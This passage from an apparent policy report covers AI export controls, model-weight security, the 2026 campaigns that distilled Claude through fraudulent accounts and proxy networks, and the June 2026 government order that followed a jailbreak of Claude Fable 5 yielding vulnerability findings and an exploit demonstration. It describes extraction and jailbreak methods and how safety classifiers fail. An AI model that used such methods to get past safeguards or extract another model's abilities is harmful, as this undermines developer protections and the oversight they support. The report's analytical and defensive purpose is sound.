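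According to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, whether the draft applies depends mainly on whether restricted technology moves out of China. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.2 trillion parameters and a bank in Riyadh wants to use it. If the bank sends its questions through an API and the weights stay in Hangzhou, the draft doesn't apply. The developer needs a license to install the model on the bank's servers. It also needs a license to run the model on its own cloud servers in Riyadh, but may get an automatic one because the ministry considers this less risky.

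### The registration duty already in force

Until the revised catalogue takes effect, a company must register on the commerce ministry's online system before it exports any technology in the annex. The announcement, from 商务部 (2026), applies this to exports that had started but not finished by October 16. It lists four triggers:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad;
- licensing technology in China for use abroad;
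- a change that gives a foreign party ownership or actual control of the technology;
- any other case in which the ministry tells a company to register.

The Hangzhou developer would probably have to register before it installed its model at the bank, because it would be licensing the technology for use abroad. The third trigger fits a sale like that of Manus, where the technology may change owners but stay on the same servers.

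The form covers the exporter, the recipient, the technology's destination and intended use, and the deal's approximate value. The announcement describes no approval step, so registration appears to inform the ministry without giving it a veto. Each company must decide whether its technology is in the annex. A developer unsure whether its model is among the world's top ten can ask the ministry but remains responsible for the decision.

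The ministry accepted comments on the draft until November 15, 2026. It is unclear whether a final catalogue has followed. A developer should check before each transfer, because the final version would replace the registration duty with bans and licenses and could change the thresholds.

### Two models against the thresholds

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token, about two to run the model and about four to work out how to adjust it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula counts only these active parameters.

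Training a closed model with 1 trillion parameters, all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The model would have fallen under 4E091 unless a more powerful open model existed. It also meets the compute test in China's draft, which is sufficient even though the model has only half the parameters that the draft's parameter test requires.

Training a model with 2.2 trillion total parameters, 100 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. This is less than a fifth of the threshold, so 4E091 would not have covered the model. It may still be restricted in China, because 2.2 trillion is over the parameter limit if the ministry counts all parameters. Chinese press comparisons use totals, which suggests that the ministry will too. If it counted only active parameters, the model would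 be far below the limit.

The training costs differ just as much. At the chip speed and rental price assumed in earlier examples, the first model would cost about $167 million and the second about $25 million.

The formula also omits training done after the main run. Developers now do a lot of this, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is scored on the results. If the main run took 9 × 10^25 operations and the later training adds 2 × 10^25, the model crosses the threshold months after the company first classified it. A company also has to decide whether to count failed runs, or the compute it used to generate training data with another model. These choices can determine whether a model close to the threshold exceeds it, but they matter little for a model ten times over.

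### How well compute stands in for danger

Compute has advantages as a legal test. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a regulator can check the claim against chip purchases or cloud bills without seeing the model. Dangerous capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and the result depends on who runs the test and how hard they try.

But compute and capability are only loosely related. DeepSeek reported that V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. One of the better models of 2024 therefore needed only about a thirtieth of the compute in the US threshold. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given capability, which is the problem Al Ramiah and colleagues raised about fixed thresholds.

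Distillation can also give a small model much of a large one's ability, while the compute-heavy part of the work counts toward another developer's total. A model can do better on a hard task by reasoning longer, which adds nothing to training compute. The threshold also misses the small, specialized biology models that worried Egan and Heim.

The parameter test seems even weaker. The total number of parameters mostly shows how much memory a model needs, and the 2.2 trillion parameter model above would exceed the limit even with a fairly modest training budget. The test's main merit is that anyone with the weights can count the parameters.

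China's top-ten test is closer to what a government presumably cares about, but it's hard to use. The many rankings of AI models often differ, and a model could be ninth when a company signs a contract and twelfth when it delivers, without becoming any less dangerous. The American exclusion for models weaker than the best open one was also relative, but it had a better rationale, which was that restricting such a model would achieve little even if it wasn't safe.

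Parts of the Chinese draft are based on what a system can do. According to 荣智慧, it would restrict agent technology that can break a task into at least 20 steps, coordinate at least 60 agents at once, or choose among at least 200 software tools, with a minimum success rate for each. These thresholds are measurable, but many harmless office assistants might also meet them. The ban on technology for generating malicious code comes closest to naming a danger directly.

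On balance, 10^26 operations is a reasonable threshold for selecting models for close review, but a bad test of which ones are dangerous. A model above the threshold may be harmless to export, and a developer that treats every model below it as safe will miss some of those it should worry about most.

### Controlling weights inside a company

An export control on model weights applies to files that engineers copy all the time. The company has to know which files the control covers, where they are, who can open them and where they have gone.

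Classification should start before training, based on the planned number of parameters and tokens. The company then has to recalculate after each major round of further training and record the figures, the date and who made the decision. Fine-tuned and compressed versions should inherit the original model's classification until someone shows that they don't need it. For China's draft, the company would also need to know whether any "important" or "core" data went into training, which is very hard to reconstruct later.

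Stored weights are hard to track because a company rarely has just one copy. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved versions of the unfinished model, and the company also keeps backups and copies on the servers that handle customer requests. Sending weights to the company's own data center in another country is normally an export, even if no customer receives them. An engineer who adds a server region in Singapore to speed up responses may not think of this as an export. The safest approach is to have the storage system block copies of controlled weights to any location that isn't on an approved list.

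The company needs a list of everyone on staff who can read the weights themselves, not just use the model. Few employees need this access. The list should also cover contractors and employees who log in while traveling. If a control also covers foreign nationals, as the deemed export rule does for technology, the list has to include citizenship and residency status.

The company should log every transfer, including the model version, sender, recipient, both locations, legal basis and approver's name. It can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, to show later exactly which version it sent. The Diffusion Rule required chip companies that used its manufacturing exception to keep accounts of the items entering and leaving each facility, and to update them at least every six months. Periodic updates work for chips because a stock count will reveal that one is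 missing. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so each transfer has to be logged automatically and immediately.

A security team also needs much of this to protect the weights from theft. It can't guard copies it doesn't know about, and theft is harder when there are fewer copies and fewer people have access. Limiting the speed of outgoing connections helps too. At 10 megabits per second, copying out the 2.2-terabyte model would take about 20 days, which gives the team time to notice.

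Export control mostly covers transfers that the company approves, while security is meant to prevent those it doesn't. Storing weights on a server in the wrong country can violate export rules even if the server is very well guarded, but an American employee who steals the weights and keeps them in Ohio hasn't exported anything. A company that thinks only about export rules may concentrate on checking employees' citizenship and give every American engineer more access than they need.

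Auditors want a complete record of where every copy of the weights is and who can open it, but that record would also be extremely useful to a thief. The company should protect the record almost as carefully as the weights, and let most of its compliance staff see only the entries they are working on.

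## Fraudulent accounts and the distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a competitor copy part of what a model can do without obtaining its weights. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's rules on location and ownership already barred all three, so the case is a test of customer screening when the names on accounts are false.

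### When distillation is ordinary practice

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to a large set of questions. The technique is common and mostly uncontroversial. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for it to cloud customers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls training on model-written text arguably the most useful method researchers have for improving models day to day.

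The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. The terms of service for leading models have forbidden this for years. American academics and small developers used to worry about those terms, according to Lambert, but no company took action against them. Anthropic uses "illicit" only for covert, unauthorized, industrial-scale campaigns. A graduate student who trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers might be breaking the terms, but wouldn't be running such a campaign.

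### The disclosures of February 2026

OpenAI made the first disclosure on February 12, when it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had disguised where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect answers automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The News.

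Google published its own findings the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, the working text a model writes before it answers. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time. Google blamed companies and researchers around the world for such attempts, without naming any company or country. In April, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, nevertheless cited the report to Congress as an accusation against Chinese companies.

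Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven labs and gave much larger numbers.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
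| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the dispute to American unease about China's progress, especially its open models.

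### Why checks at sign-up failed

The labs mostly used accounts that somebody else had opened, so checking the identity of the person opening an account would usually not reveal the lab using it. Proxy services create accounts with false identities or stolen payment cards, then resell access to people and companies that Anthropic bars. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

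Better document checks would catch some of the false identities, but not the use of a stolen API key, the code that lets a customer's software use the model, because the account belongs to a real company that passed the checks. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to its parent. Anthropic could bar that company under the ownership rule only if it knew who owned it. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It didn't need an account to do this, so customer checks could not have stopped it directly.

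Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them and collected the answers for training. One of DeepSeek's users was working with data from a Russian government agency associated with the Ministry of Defense. Screening couldn't have caught this, because Anthropic presumably had neither DeepSeek's name nor the user's. Sanctions liability is strict, so if a blocked person's requests reached Claude this way, Anthropic could in principle owe a penalty even though it had no way to identify that person.

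### What revealed the campaigns

Anthropic found the campaigns largely by comparing accounts. The February totals average about 690 exchanges per account, which is normal for someone who uses Claude at work. Alibaba's later campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A business running Claude as an automated agent can easily exceed that. A usage limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many paying customers.

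The individual prompts looked harmless. In one example from Anthropic, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to trace accounts to particular researchers at the company. Metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

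A developer collects some of this information at sign-up, but it is of little use until a second account uses the same payment card. Microsoft had a similar problem in its sanctions case, where its screening system didn't combine revealing customer details held in different databases.

Other companies can have evidence that a developer lacks. Partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms corroborated some of Anthropic's attributions. Zhipu's campaign shows why this helps. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had another American developer's model solve hacking challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic could see the grading and the other developer could see the solving, but either activity alone could pass for normal use.

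### How strong the evidence of attribution is

Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and describes the kinds of evidence behind them, such as IP addresses and metadata. But its February report contains no IP addresses, payment records or metadata samples, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic has understandable reasons to withhold these details, since publishing them would expose personal data and help the labs avoid detection next time.

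The evidence that the labs used these accounts seems stronger than the evidence about what they did with each exchange. Metadata that points to a named researcher is hard to explain unless the lab was involved. But a researcher at an AI lab might also use Claude to fix a bug rather than to collect training data, and proxy services carry many customers' traffic. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and it doesn't explain how it divided the totals. It also says Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the requests it relayed, so some of the exchanges may never have become training data.

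The US government has backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from two security agencies and the federal police, names six Chinese firms. This adds some weight, because the agencies may have their own sources. But they published no underlying evidence, and some of the details are odd:

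- They list the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. R1 came out in January 2025, before any of the Claude models listed, so the agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3.
- They list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled. OpenAI gives that model's weights away, so nobody needs a false account to use it.
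- They say Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5. In its own September account of the campaigns, Anthropic mentions Fable only as a target that Zhipu gave up on.

People at these labs very likely used Claude through false accounts and trained models on some of its answers. The exact totals are less certain.

### Terms of service or export law

In February, Anthropic accused the labs of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Google and the three agencies also referred to breached terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed the campaigns undermine export controls, but conduct can undermine a law's purpose without breaking the law.

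The labs probably didn't violate the EAR just by obtaining Claude's answers, because those answers are generally a service and the labs never received the weights. Adding the labs to the Entity List wouldn't by itself change this. BIS had already listed SenseTime and Zhipu for other reasons.

There are exceptions. BIS can control access to a particular model by letter, as it did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Some controls on support for foreign military intelligence also cover services provided by US persons, but only if the provider knows whom it is helping. Using stolen cards or API keys can also be a crime under ordinary fraud law, regardless of the export rules.

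According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on April 22, 2026. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorize sanctions against them. It had apparently not passed by November 15, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

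### How much the outputs could have helped

Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives about 150 to 400 billion in total. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used a dataset of about 20 billion tokens for fine-tuning on example answers. The two labs could have collected roughly 8 to 20 times as much, enough to improve a model meaningfully.

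On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek's V3. The estimate probably overstates what the distillers obtained, since much of a long exchange can be the user's own code or documents.

More outputs from a teacher model don't always improve the student model, and Lambert notes that they sometimes make it worse, for reasons researchers have to work out case by case. Reinforcement learning also requires a model to learn from its own attempts, which a lab can't get from Claude, and generating them takes most of the computing power. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), even the White House, which accused China of industrial-scale theft, said that the copies don't match the full capabilities of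 the originals.

Token counts don't reflect some of the most useful help. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Zhipu used it to filter training data and write practice tasks. A lab can use such grades and tasks in its own reinforcement learning. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. It found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges barely mention those subjects. Claude's safeguards don't transfer with those abilities. Anthropic gives no figures for these findings in the September report.

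The three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese labs' development, while Lambert, writing before the larger totals came out, didn't consider it a crucial factor. The evidence fits a view between these two. Distillation probably helped a good deal with particular skills, such as coding and using software tools, but the labs still had to do most of the work of building a strong model themselves.

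### Anthropic's interest in chip controls

Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it used the February report to argue for them. It said the Chinese labs' fast progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because that progress depended in significant part on American models. It also said distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic was again using distillation to argue for tighter controls.

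The claim about the labs' progress is reasonable, but it depends on how much distillation helped, and Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate. The claim that distillation needs chips is only partly convincing. A lab needs chips to train on a model's answers, but very few to collect those answers. Lambert describes access to other companies' models as a shortcut to more computing power. If so, a shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive. Lambert still expects limits on chip sales to have far more effect than attempts to stop distillation.

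Anthropic also competes with these labs for customers. Fortune discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion settlement the company had reached with authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

These points don't show that Anthropic's claims are false. Anthropic had to make the unflattering admission that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, and OpenAI described similar conduct by DeepSeek. But Anthropic is a more reliable source on the traffic on its own servers than on what that traffic proves about chip policy.

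### What governments and developers have done since

On April 23, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo promising to share information with developers and help them detect distillation. Bloomberg Government called the memo the first major US response in *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). It came shortly before President Trump's trip to Beijing, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The policy institute IAPS called for specific accountability mechanisms to supplement the memo in *AI Distillation Attacks*. By mid-October, the government had not put any of the labs on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

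In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that developers watch for abnormal use and compare activity with cloud providers and other developers. According to Fudan's analysis, companies already coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing technical indicators, such as an IP address that many false accounts use, should raise fewer antitrust problems than sharing customer lists.

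The agencies also advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training. The risk is that a customer wrongly suspected of distillation may never find out that they are getting slightly worse answers, whereas one wrongly refused at sign-up can at least complain.

Anthropic has concentrated on making stolen conversations less useful. Claude now summarizes its reasoning, and new API accounts can no longer freely edit earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to extract the reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges on its help page that some honest developers had to change their software as a result. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that the new defenses cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic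 Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says this was measured in reasoning tokens extracted. That measure can't include campaigns Anthropic hasn't noticed, and it may not reflect sales of ordinary answers.

Distillers can also turn to other sources. After Fable's safeguards frustrated Zhipu, its employees switched to an older Claude model and another developer's model because they thought those had weaker protections. Martindale considers purchased conversations harder to stop than direct campaigns. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that American measures will defeat the resale market.

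### Identity checks and monitoring in one program

A developer can use identity checks to determine whether it may serve the person who opened an account, and monitoring to see what a group of accounts is doing and sometimes who is behind them. It needs both, because a verified customer can start reselling access the next day, and a blocked person may use a chatbot in an ordinary way.

Developers can use monitoring to help decide which customers to check more closely. Anthropic may require identification when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. This takes less work than examining every customer thoroughly, although a developer may want stronger checks from the start for its most sensitive capabilities.

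Banning accounts one at a time doesn't work well against a network. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to identify the organization behind suspicious accounts and act against all of them together. This can mean leaving some accounts open while staff map the network. A developer is free to do this if the only problem is a breach of its own terms. If the investigation turns up a blocked person, the developer must stop serving that person immediately, even if this alerts the rest of the network.

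Once an analyst traces traffic to a foreign military user, the company may be treated as knowing about it, so the monitoring team needs a direct way to alert the sanctions officer. Choosing not to investigate would also carry legal risk.

The team also has to separate the distillers from innocent customers whose accounts appear linked to theirs. The owner of a stolen API key needs a new key rather than a ban, and two honest customers may share an IP address because they work in the same building. The developer should record what linked each closed account to the campaign and who decided to close it, so that someone else can review the decision if the customer appeals.

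## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

Anthropic could develop its checks on distillers and Chinese-owned companies at its own pace, but on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered it to check immediately whether each user of its two newest models was a foreign national. Anthropic couldn't tell, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Officials were worried that people could get around one model's safeguards, and they used export law to stop the company from offering that model.

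### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. It released Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous.

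Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies had contacted senior officials by the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

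Accounts of Friday, June 12 differ a little. Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

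The letter required Anthropic to get a license before exporting, reexporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign national access to it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the first round of talks ended on Tuesday without a deal. Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 after almost three weeks offline.

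### Why an order about foreigners disabled the models for everyone

The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but to do so the company would have had to know which users were American. As under the deemed export rule, permanent residents and members of protected groups such as refugees didn't count as foreign. A French engineer in Boston could therefore have kept using Fable with a green card, but not on a work visa.

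Most of what a developer knows about its users doesn't answer this question. An IP address suggests where someone is, and a payment card suggests where they bank. Anthropic had begun checking some users' identity documents in April, but even those are often inconclusive. An American driver's license doesn't prove citizenship, and a French passport doesn't show whether its holder also has a green card.

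To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed to:

- collect a US passport, green card or similar proof from every individual user, and check that it was genuine;
- get each business customer to establish the status of its own staff and keep the others out;
- get companies that build apps on Claude to do the same for the apps' users, whom Anthropic doesn't deal with directly;
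- arrange all this with the cloud providers that resell the models;
- link each person's status to their login, so that a colleague couldn't borrow the account.

Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them submitted documents and software cleared all but 2%, reviewing the remaining two million cases at ten minutes each would take more than 160 people a full year. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. The advice is sensible for the next order, but nobody could have built such controls in an evening.

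Limiting service to organizations registered in the United States wouldn't have worked for Anthropic either, because American companies employ foreigners. One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, had Canadian software developers working from Canada.

The penalties also gave Anthropic a reason to shut off the models for everyone. If each foreign user counted as one violation, 10,000 of them would expose the company to about $3.7 billion in civil penalties at the statutory maximum. Cutting off all American users was legal, although Anthropic lost revenue and goodwill by doing so.

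Unlike the recipient of a typical is-informed letter, Anthropic had no named buyers to cut off. That evening it needed a reliable way to turn off one model everywhere at once (in its chat app, coding tools and API, on three companies' clouds, and in its partners' accounts) while keeping its other models running. Someone also had to read the definitions in the letter, decide whether any access could lawfully continue, and record when each channel closed.

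The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign researchers. Anthropic could have sorted its employees much faster than its customers, because employers in the United States already record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or someone with another right to work. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that a control on the weights could bar some of the people needed to fix the safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he also saw a longer-term harm, since American developers depend heavily on foreign talent.

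Lutnick's second letter largely removed the nationality problem for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it exempted the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. A compliance team could check that many names by hand, and it no longer had to verify anyone's nationality. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, so the team also had to be ready to remove a name.

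### The government's case

Officials could start from Anthropic's own warning in April, when it first shared a Mythos model, that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wide release. Such a model can discover unknown flaws and combine several of them into a working attack without human help. Fable 5 was that kind of model behind a set of filters. If the filters failed, anyone with a subscription might have a tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

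The warning also came from Amazon, which had little obvious reason to exaggerate because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown. According to Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a White House official said the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".

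Officials say they tried a milder remedy first. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who still advised the administration, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). Another senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

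Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials spoke of broken trust. A senior official blamed the company's reaction to the concerns, Lawrence reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Another complaint, from an official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), was that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

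The case for acting first and arguing later is serious. BIS advises companies to start by holding a doubtful transaction, and the government could say it was treating the model the same way. A few weeks without Fable were recoverable, but a successful attack on a bank or a power grid might not have been.

This argument is weaker for Mythos 5. Its users were vetted partners who already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's filters gave them little new. Officials had separate worries about some of those partners, particularly those abroad, and the NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. The order also disrupted security work. Companies that were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws lost access to it, as did the UK's AI Security Institute, which was still testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over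 Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object.

Some critics suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, which fits a real security concern better than a plan to punish the company, although the earlier feud probably made officials less willing to take Anthropic's word.

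### What the bypass produced

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the vulnerabilities it had seen were few, minor and already known. It later added that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

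Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several of them, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. The company concluded that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

This is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, because Amazon and the government both had the report and either could have exposed a false claim about it. It is weaker evidence about how far the technique could go. The weaker models matched Fable on the code Amazon tried, but a skilled attacker could have used the same prompts on harder code, where Fable might have found something that Haiku couldn't. Anthropic doesn't describe testing this.

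Anthropic also called the result a borderline case. It deliberately has its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore get past the filter but reach only harmless material within that margin. That explanation seems right for finding simple bugs. But Anthropic lists exploit development under "high-risk dual use" in the blocked uses it published after Fable's return. By that standard, the one exploit demonstration was more than a borderline failure, even if many other models would have written the exploit.

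Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly thought the order went too far. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. She doesn't consider that a jailbreak, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration. He thought the government should concentrate on hardening computer systems. His example suggests that the order left similar dangers in place, but it could equally support stricter controls on more models.

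*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the severity of Amazon's finding as unresolved and gives reasons to doubt that any developer could have met a demand for safeguards that nobody can bypass. A classifier learns the boundary between safe and dangerous requests from examples, and it will always misclassify some requests. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. The institute also found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours that worked on single exchanges, and extended it to longer tasks within days. Anthropic had reported this itself, but maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable.

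Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The figure covers only one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office inside the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the department needed to take the model offline.

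The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how many more. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more coding request in every 200, it would interrupt 50,000 more requests a day on a service that handles ten million. A weaker model answers the flagged requests instead.

### The legal grounds and the objections

Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, which confirmed that it was an is-informed letter. Commerce relied on two provisions.

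The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency review and public notice process in the next paragraph of the statute. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Commerce might answer that an interim control is supposed to come before the full process, but the letter did not make that argument.

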